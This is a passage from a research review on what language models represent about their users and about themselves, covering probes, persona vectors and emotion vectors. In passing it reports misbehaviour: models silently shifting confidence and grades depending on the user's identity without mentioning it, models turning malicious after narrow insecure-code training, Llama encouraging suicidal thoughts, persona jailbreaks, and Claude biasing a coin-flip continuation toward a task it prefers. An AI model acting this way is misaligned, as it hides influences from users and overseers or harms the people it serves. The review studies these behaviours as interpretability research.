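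This is plausible and agrees with other evidence that the best layers for reading and steering can differ. But a change made near the last layer has few layers left to fade in, so E would tend to rise with depth anyway. E also depends on a probe in a part of the network where expertise was barely readable. Measured more directly, late changes altered about a third of the five most probable next words, while changes at layer 8 altered almost none. However, the added difference contained everything that distinguished the two conversations, so something other than expertise may have altered the words.

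### Who the user is

Models can identify some individual users from their writing. *Language Models Model Us* mentions an early case where an untuned version of GPT-4 named the blogger Gwern, with 92% confidence, from a comment of about 300 words. Two years later, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured this ability on a large scale in *Frontier models need only one text*. They asked models to name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates.

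The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The share rose to 69% for people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, and fell to 2% for people with none. On recent public texts, the model was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more.

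How accurately a model identifies a writer depends on how much information it already has about that person. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the reviewers' names alone and asked it to rate how familiar each person was, from 0 to 3. It later named the correct reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3 and for none of those by people it had rated 0.

Style only partly explains how models identify authors. For 34 recent papers, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two people who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time. Rewriting Reddit comments to disguise their style lowered its accuracy from 16.8% to 10.4%, so the comments still contained much of the identifying information.

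*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Kelsey Piper, The Argument, 2026) describes similar results from the journalist's informal tests. Claude Opus 4.7 identified Piper from 125 words of an unpublished draft, but its explanations were often nonsense. One was that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed. It failed to identify friends of hers who had little public writing, though it sometimes guessed other people in their circle. A display of the model's stated reasons for recognising someone could therefore give the wrong reasons even when the model had identified the right person.

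All of this evidence comes from asking models to identify people, so it shows that they can identify some of them, but not that they do so in a conversation where nobody asks.

### How a recognised name changes the answers

Models are often given information about the user and don't have to infer it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the e-mail address of the user's account in the model's input. In a 2026 study for Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether such information changes answers that shouldn't depend on the user.

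They wrote 280 identities, 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude received an e-mail address for each one and a memory file with a name and a professional background. It then did four tasks, each with about 100 questions that were the same for every identity:

- choose an action in an ethical dilemma, then state how confident it is that it would really act that way
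- estimate its chance of solving a very hard problem
- grade another answer from 1 to 10
- respond to requests that might or might not be harmful

When the user was a well-known person in AI rather than an ordinary user, Claude's confidence in its own conduct was lower by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving problems by 1.5 points and its grades by 0.11. It was also more likely to reason before answering, by 4 points in the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. The shifts were smaller but in the same direction for invented people at the same organisations, so both the name and the employer seem to matter.

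A few names had much larger effects. The name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, lowered confidence by 5 points, made reasoning 25 points more frequent, and lowered suspicion of borderline requests by 7.3 points. The name of Emily Bender, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, raised suspicion by 14 points. Zhong and colleagues stress that these figures measure how models react to a name and are not evidence about the people. The most influential names also vary between models. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th.

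The researchers compared how 24 models from six families responded to Askell and to ordinary users. With Askell, 22 models showed lower confidence, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In one version of the grading task, 21 models gave lower grades, 13 of them significantly lower. In another version, 22 did, 12 of them significantly. No model showed a significant shift in the opposite direction.

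The models seldom mentioned any of this. In the main experiment, a second model found a reference to who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 samples of Claude's reasoning, or 0.84%. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for the Claude models in this experiment, so the full text may contain more. But the drop in confidence persisted when the researchers turned reasoning off, so it doesn't depend on anything the model writes first. Older models mentioned the user more often, with GLM-4.6 doing so in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

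A display that summarised the chatbot's replies or its reasoning would therefore miss this influence. Users couldn't detect it from the answers either, because a shift of one or two points only shows up across many questions that are identical except for the name. Reading the influence from the model's activations would be the most direct remedy, but the study measured only behaviour, so nobody has shown which activation pattern to measure. Researchers could look for one in GLM-5.2, whose activations can be inspected, by subtracting the activations for an unknown person from those for a recognised colleague at the same organisation. They could then remove that difference during a run and check whether the model's confidence returns to normal.

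### How the user model changes during a conversation

The informal study of user beliefs suggests that Qwen3-8B retrieves a user's belief from the message that first implied it, rather than keeping a profile of the user and amending it after each message. When the user returned to the subject after the detour, the study blocked attention from the last token to that first message. A newly trained probe then identified the belief only 38% to 40% of the time, where chance is about 33%. A probe for whether the statement was true still scored above 80%, so the model had not broken down in general.

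The model apparently retrieves the belief from the earlier message when it is relevant instead of carrying it forward, although it may also carry a copy that a linear probe can't read. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that Claude's emotion directions mostly track what is relevant at the current token and don't persistently store anyone's state. If user models work this way in general, a display has to take new readings throughout the conversation. A single correction may also not last, because later tokens can still attend to the original message.

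Re-reading the conversation should let a model update its estimate of the user's age quickly. Another informal experiment, on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, tested this by changing the speaker partway through a conversation. In some cases a child announced that a parent was taking over, and in others a message about dinosaurs was followed by one about project deadlines, with no announcement. The probe switched to the new age group almost at once after an announcement, but took up to two further exchanges on average without one. The experiment used only four conversations for each change of age group, and the probes were trained on the same role-played conversations in which Garg found that word counts predict age almost perfectly. The speed may therefore reflect how quickly the vocabulary changed. When the experimenter asked the model directly for the user's age group, its answer was nearly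 always "child".

Assumptions can also build up over a long conversation. Cheng and colleagues scored eight real transcripts, each with more than 500 turns, from six people who had suffered serious psychological harm during delusional exchanges with chatbots. Scores from GPT-4o and Gemini for assumptions such as "seeks emotional support" rose as the conversations went on, while Llama's fell, perhaps because it handles long texts less well. These models read the transcripts afterwards, so the scores may reflect a real change in what the users wanted as much as a growing error in the chatbots.

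Some products do keep a profile, as written notes that the chatbot carries from one conversation to the next. A guess saved in these notes can become a permanent record. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and had them perform tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model judged that 35% to 49% of each model's claims about the person were unsupported by the facts. Some unsupported claims were unavoidable, because describing an unseen apartment requires inventing details. The models were also poor at identifying their own unsupported claims. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49% that way.

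In a pilot with eight rounds of conversation, most of the models added about 5 to 15 inferred attributes to their notes in each round. The five that accumulated attributes fastest removed at most 5% of earlier ones. Sun and colleagues treat these results as suggestive, because the pilot involved only two invented people and the models were instructed to preserve what they had already noted. Since the notes are ordinary text, unlike activations, a display could show them without a probe or decoder and mark which entries the user actually stated.

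## What a model represents about its own knowledge and abilities

Before relying on a chatbot's answer, a user would want to know whether the chatbot knows the fact or can do the task. Anything the network represents about this is part of the system model. In the narrow sense of that term, a readout of the system model should predict this network's mistakes, not just identify questions that most networks get wrong. Most studies have looked for something weaker, a signal that predicts whether an answer will be right.

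### Two early measures

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, used two measures of self-knowledge. P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that an answer it has proposed is true. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's prediction of whether it can answer a question, which the researchers trained it to make before proposing an answer.

The larger models tested gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, and P(True) worked on a range of open-ended tasks. P(IK) partly carried over to new kinds of task, but its probabilities were less reliable there. It also rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint for solving a maths problem. This is what we would expect if P(IK) estimates what the model can answer now rather than how hard the question is in general, but a classifier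 that had merely learned to notice helpful text would behave the same way.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its share of right answers, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence. Suppose the model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap in this bin is 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

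ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If the model also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and gets 180 right, that bin has no gap, and the ECE is (100/400) × 0.20 + (300/400) × 0 = 0.05.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was right 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. Its stated probabilities had an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe on its activations.

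A confidence score can have a low ECE without being useful. If a model gets 70% of questions right and its confidence is 70% on every answer, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help anyone tell which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

### Predicting success from the question

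In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues recorded activations from six open models at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activation vector for questions it went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong, then scored new questions along this direction.

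They found the direction using TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, and applied it to other subjects without retraining. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a text-only classifier that used a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Questions | Probe | Text only | Stated confidence |
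|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

For the other five models, the text-only classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA itself. By Garg's standard, those scores would be no evidence that the models represent their own knowledge. The new subjects provide better evidence, because the probe beat the text-only classifier in 23 of 24 combinations of model and subject, excluding GSM8K, on which every method was close to chance. The probe evidently detected something more general than the wording of quiz questions.

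The score may reflect how much the model has learned about a person, without showing whether it knows a particular date. On Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, but an answer about A. A. Milne that was wrong by ten years also scored high. Replies of "I don't know" scored lowest.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 that respond to whether the model is familiar with a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. They asked Gemma for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

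They then looked for directions that were active for one group but not the other across all four categories. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The best of these directions were in the middle layers.

Steering along these directions changed whether the model refused to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma 2 refuse nearly all questions about unknown names, and also one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent a fact about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The added vectors were about twice as long as a normal activation vector, so they may have put the model in an unnatural state. But refusals also fell sharply when the weights were altered so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, which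 is better evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

The "unknown" direction seems to work partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, which they need to retrieve facts about it. The effects on refusal were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* credits Lindsey and colleagues with confirming the link in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

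This mechanism could explain some invented answers. If a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact, the "known" feature may suppress an appropriate refusal. A display that showed only this feature would then wrongly suggest to the user that the answer was reliable.

Refusals are also a poor guide to what a model doesn't know. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests this with 784 questions, some about events after the models' training data ended and some about obscure earlier facts, such as who won the Oscar for Best Actor in 1968. Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of the questions about obscure earlier facts wrong but never refused one. All 147 questions it refused were about later events, and nearly all the questions about those events named a year. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions about recent years more than questions it couldn't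 answer.

Steering on Qwen supports this. Steering towards refusal made most invented answers open like a refusal, but only about a third of the replies went on to refuse. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without steering its activations, had the same effect. Steering in the opposite direction mostly turned refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control how a reply begins rather than what the model knows.

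Activations reveal more about correctness in some models than in others. On Qwen, a probe predicting whether the answer would be right beat the best text-only baseline by at most 3 percentage points. On Llama 3.2 3B, with two other sets of questions, the margin was 21 to 25 points. This may be because Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly, while the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such training.

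### Whether the model can do the task

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began to write, whether it would solve a maths or programming problem. One of the models they studied, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, has three levels of reasoning effort. It attempted each maths problem five times, and the researchers counted the problem as solved if the most common answer was right.

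| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, probe | AUROC, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The more the model reasoned, the less accurately a linear probe could predict the outcome in advance, probably because the outcome then depended more on steps the model had yet to take. That can't be the whole explanation, because a nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level of reasoning. On programming problems, a probe of the model's activations sometimes did little or no better than a classifier that used only the problem's word counts. For one model trained to reason, the probe scored 0.81 and the word-count classifier 0.83.

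Lugoloobi and colleagues also used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. Probes on the activations predicted how hard the students found the problems, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. For the model's own success rate, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64. But on GPT-OSS, a probe trained on the model's successes predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did, so the probe wasn't simply measuring how hard the problems are for people.

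The researchers used such predictions to send each problem to a model that was likely to solve it at low cost. This matched the accuracy of their best model on one maths benchmark and cost up to 70% less.

Forecasting success at the start would be even harder for an agent that works for hours, because the outcome depends on files it hasn't opened and errors it hasn't made, and the initial activations contain none of this. A display would have to revise its forecast as the work went on. It also couldn't just rely on the agent's own estimate, since Zhong and colleagues found that Claude's stated chance of solving a hard problem changed slightly with the user's name.

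### The gap between internal and stated confidence

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal and stated confidence in the same answers. Two reasoning models answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets, repeating each question ten times, and gave a confidence from 1 to 100. A linear probe trained only on TriviaQA read the activations between the reasoning and the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

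| Dataset | Answers right | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

On SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions, the model's stated confidence was off by 66 percentage points on average. A probe that always gave 7% would have had almost no calibration error there, but this probe was trained on questions the model usually got right, so it had to lower its estimates without having been trained to do so. The probe was less good at predicting which of the hard questions the model would get right. On the other model, Ministral-3-8B, its AUROC there was only 0.63.

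The probe is also poor at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Its AUROC within a question was about 0.65, and choosing the highest-scoring answer worked no better than choosing the most common one. It mainly separates questions the model tends to answer correctly from those it tends to get wrong. A display based on the probe could warn a user about a whole question, but would be a weak guide to whether a particular answer is correct.

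One explanation for the gap is that models represent the two kinds of confidence separately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models answer each question 50 times without mentioning confidence. On Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe's score correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers. They trained a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence, and its direction was almost at right angles to the first probe's, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the direction that predicts whether a model will later stand by its answer or abstain was also almost at right angles to the one for correctness.

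Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes to predict correctness on different sets of questions and found that the probes' directions were mostly at right angles to one another. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the probes read unrelated signals. A probe's weights also depend on how much the activations vary, so probes that read related signals can still point in different directions.

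Steering gives clearer evidence that a model's stated confidence can change a great deal without any change in what it knows. Miao and Ungar had Llama 3.1 8B rate its confidence on TriviaQA questions without answering them. Steering the model along the direction for stated confidence moved its average rating from 48% to anywhere between 18% and 88%. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was worse when a model had to give an answer and a rating together. In that setup, Qwen2.5-7B's directions for high confidence and high accuracy were nearly opposite at some layers.

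The stated confidence can be improved, however. Miao and Ungar used the correctness probe to decide how far to steer it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Xi and colleagues used their probe only for training. They replaced the confidence stated in Qwen's own reasoning with the probe's score. For example, when Qwen wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, they changed its stated confidence from 85% to 66%. They kept examples whose wording still fitted the new number and trained Qwen's base model on them. On new datasets, the average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Users could then get a fairly well-calibrated number without access to activations. Decoders might benefit from similar training, since Torrielli and colleagues found that decoders' stated confidence is useless too.

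### When the model is wrong but sure

Researchers train a correctness probe on whether a model's answers are right, but the model's judgement of its own answers is usually accurate, so the probe could be reading either correctness or that judgement. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by looking at cases where they conflict. In one, a model miscalculates 14 × 14 as 197 and, when asked whether it believes the answer, gives "yes" a probability of 86%.

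Lu sorted answers into four groups: right and endorsed by the model (A), right but rejected (B), wrong but endorsed (C), and wrong and rejected (D). If μ stands for a group's average activation vector, the directions for the model's judgment and for actual correctness are

w_judgment = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

w_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)].

The two add up to μ_A − μ_D. If a researcher compares only right answers that the model endorses with wrong ones that it rejects, the direction mixes the two signals, and its scores alone don't show which one matters. The researcher can separate them by checking whether the direction ranks B (right answers the model rejects) above C (wrong answers it endorses), as it would if it tracked correctness, or below C, as it would if it tracked the model's judgment.

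In four models, Lu fitted directions on maths problems and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa. The direction for the model's judgment carried over in all eight cases, while the direction for correctness did worse than chance in every case. Even a direction trained only on whether answers were right ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu selected cases where the model was confident about its judgment, so the study doesn't show how often this problem would arise in ordinary use.

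Such a probe may accurately show what the model believes even when that belief is wrong, as with the readout of "French" for a tourist from Ohio. But a user who read it as the probability that the answer is correct would be misled in the cases where a warning matters most.

### Detecting invented facts in the text

A long answer can contain one invented date among many correct facts, and a single score for the question can't show which fact is wrong. Probes can be read repeatedly while the model writes. The probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* gives an estimate at every stage of the reasoning, even before the model settles on an answer. Later readings seem better. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes on activations from after the solution had lower calibration error through most of the network than probes on activations from before it.

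*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes can also detect from a model's activations when it is working from a corrupted step in the middle of a chain of reasoning. The confidence the model states at the end doesn't reflect the error, because it works more like a yes-or-no check of whether the final answer looks plausible. The layers that produce the answer don't seem to use the information about the error that the probes detect.

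*HalluSAE* (2026) also looks for the type of error. It uses a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, and links two of them to wrong numbers and two others to replacing one name with another. A warning that a number may be wrong would tell the user what to check. But a designer would first need to know how often the wrong-number features are active when the number is correct, because users would soon ignore a detector that flagged most numbers.

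### The model's ability or the question's difficulty

Even a probe that beats a text-only classifier may have detected only that a question is hard or its subject rare, because a network's activations describe a question much more richly than word counts do. The best check is whether another model can predict the same mistakes equally well.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalized Correctness Models* that another model can predict whether a model will answer correctly as well as the model itself can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from exam questions alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do as well. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge. When the two models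 also saw the answers given, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers.

More usefully, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. Given a question and an answer from Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a version trained only on Llama's record. Much of what helps predict one model's mistakes is therefore common to several models.

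Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made the same comparison with probes, predicting each model's success from its own activations on the question and from those of other models. On complete datasets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. This overlap could hide any self-knowledge, because a sign that one model knows an answer is usually a good sign that another does too.

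The researchers therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage closed only about 5% of the gap between the best competing probe and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a larger model as a competitor, the advantage averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts.

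This test puts the competing probe at a disadvantage. If the other model's activations show that it knows the answer, they mislead the probe, because the first model must have got the question wrong. The test may therefore exaggerate the advantage. But the activations can only mislead the probe in this way if they contain information about the other model's own knowledge, so there is still evidence that such information exists.

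On maths problems, probes predicted a model's success no better from its own activations than from another model's, even on questions where the models disagreed. A readout for factual questions may therefore show a little of what the particular model knows, while one for maths is closer to a rating of the problem's difficulty. This rating could still be useful to someone using a closed model, because a designer could get it by running the same question through an open one.

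## What a model represents about its own character and current activity

A chatbot may also represent the role it is playing, whether it is writing fiction, whether the situation looks like a test, and ideas it never mentions in its reply. All of these could belong to a system model in the loose sense, because they correlate with the system's behavior. Whether any of them represents the system itself depends on what counts as a chatbot's "self".

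### Whose self a system model describes

Developers first train a language model to predict text of every kind, a stage called pre-training. To continue a story well, the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a pre-trained network can simulate many such characters, and that post-training on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" selects and refines one of them. On their account, chatbot users deal mainly with this character. They credit earlier writers with the idea.

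Much of the evidence for this account concerns how training on one narrow behaviour affects others. A model trained to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it may start saying it wants to harm people. This makes sense if each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would write such code. When the users in the examples ask for insecure code, the model learns to write it without becoming malicious, because doing what someone asks doesn't suggest malice. The account also explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" when a user asks why humans crave sugar.

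Studies of activations support the same conclusion. One feature in GPT-4o strongly controls the malicious behaviour that follows this kind of training, and it also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues concede that this evidence may be biased, because representations that post-training creates from scratch may be harder for researchers to interpret.

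If the account is right, "self" can mean either the network or the Assistant, and a readout of one may be wrong about the other. The signals that predict wrong answers mostly concern what information the network has. A readout of "patient and polite" describes the character, and it should change if the user asks the model to play a rude pirate. A network that can explain DNA can also write dialogue for a medieval doctor who has never heard of it, so a display labelled "what the AI knows" would have to specify whether it refers to the network or the doctor.

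Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. The possibilities range from a network that has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant to one that is a neutral simulator. One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences can also affect what the network writes as the user. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide between a task that Claude likes and one that it dislikes, and the text breaks off just before the result. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message 88% of the time with the result that led to the task it likes, and 1% of the time with the other result. The bias was similar across 50 variants, while the pre-trained network typically gave each result about 50% of the time.

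### Persona vectors and the assistant direction

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that built the dashboard) introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. From this, an automated procedure produces contrasting prompts, some of which encourage the trait and some of which discourage it. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two groups of answers:

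v = mean(h | trait present) − mean(h | trait absent).

Researchers monitor a trait during a conversation by computing how far each new activation lies along v, as with the gender vector. According to Marks and colleagues, the vectors for "evil", sycophancy and inventing facts each produce the behaviour when added to the activations. Instructions, examples in the conversation and training data can all strengthen or weaken these vectors. The "evil" vector breaks down into smaller features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which also respond to such passages in ordinary text. Persona vectors therefore fit only the loose sense of a system model, because they track how nasty or flattering the current text is, regardless of who is supposed to be speaking.

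In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. They had three open models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five instructions for each role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that stayed in character. The models also answered the questions as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for these default answers minus the average over the roles.

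This contrast emerged from the data. When the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, the default Assistant lay close to one end in all three models, near reviewers and consultants and far from ghosts and bards. Steering Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant also changed how it described itself. When instructed to act as a debugger, it normally gave its name as Qwen, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

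To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved far from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

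A numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had just moved. The model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, although the researchers' word for this, "drift", suggests a gradual movement. A designer could estimate much of that position from the message alone, so by Garg's standard this readout has a high floor.

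The position partly predicts later behaviour. Lu and colleagues put the models in various roles, recorded their positions, and then asked them 440 harmful questions. The correlation between distance from the Assistant and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also matters, since models gave more harmful answers as a "demon" than as an "angel", although the two roles lie about equally far from the Assistant.

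A better test of cause is a method the researchers call activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a chosen minimum, then

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

With τ = 5, capping raises an activation that measures 3 along the axis to 5 and leaves one that measures 7 unchanged. On prompts that use a persona to bypass a model's safety training, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This evidence is less open to the objection about unnatural pushes, because capping only restores a value that is common in the model's own answers.

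The axis is closer than persona vectors to a representation of the system, since it affects what the model calls itself. But it probably represents a type of character. When the researchers added it to pre-trained networks, which had not been trained as assistants, the networks more often completed "My job is to" by describing the work of therapists and consultants. A further test would be to check whether the axis distinguishes the Assistant's answers from a human consultant's. Anthropic has published a research demo that shows readings along the axis.

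### Emotion-like states

Sofroniew and colleagues made emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion.

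The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers, even on the user's cheerful words. The user isn't terrified, so the reading seems to reflect an assessment of the situation. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a separate study, keeps emotion words out of all its input texts because vectors might otherwise respond only to those words.

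The emotion vectors also affect choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for "be trusted with something important to someone". Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with that vector's own correlation with the scores. The added vectors were large, at half the average length of an activation vector, but general disruption would not easily explain such an orderly pattern.

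The best place to take a reading for a display is just before the reply. Emotion readings taken there correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message, though this comparison used only eight prompts. To look for a lasting mood, the researchers trained a probe to detect emotions that a character has but doesn't express. The probe did well on their own dialogues, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so they suspect that it had learned quirks of the training data.

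The vectors come from stories about other people, and the same directions apply to whoever is speaking, so they too support only the loose sense. A readout of "calm" can help predict the tone of the next reply, but it doesn't show that Claude represents itself as calm, let alone that it feels anything.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Researchers have to choose a trait or emotion before they can make a vector for it. The Jacobian lens doesn't require that choice and turns any activation into a list of words that the model is ready to output. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the method.

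The method starts with the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ and some token t. A small change to any number in h_ℓ will slightly change the vectors in the last layer, both at that token and at later ones. A table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. The researchers compute it at many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t.

Suppose a small push in some direction raises the model's score for "spider" by 3 in a text about webs and by 0 in both a recipe and an invoice, so the average effect is 1. The effect in a single text depends both on what the direction represents and on how the model uses it in that text. Averaging over texts keeps the direction's general tendency to lead to the word.

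To read an activation, one multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the network's usual output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The logit lens, which Chen and colleagues used on Llama, is the same calculation without J_ℓ. It therefore assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one, and it works less well in earlier layers.

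Once J_ℓ has been computed, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, far less computation than a natural language autoencoder uses to write its paragraphs. But the lens can only name concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", a hidden instruction in text that a model reads, shows up as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how words belong together, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts. Readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers just predict the next word.

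### The workspace experiments

The study's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a piece of information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the directions the lens finds play a similar role in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

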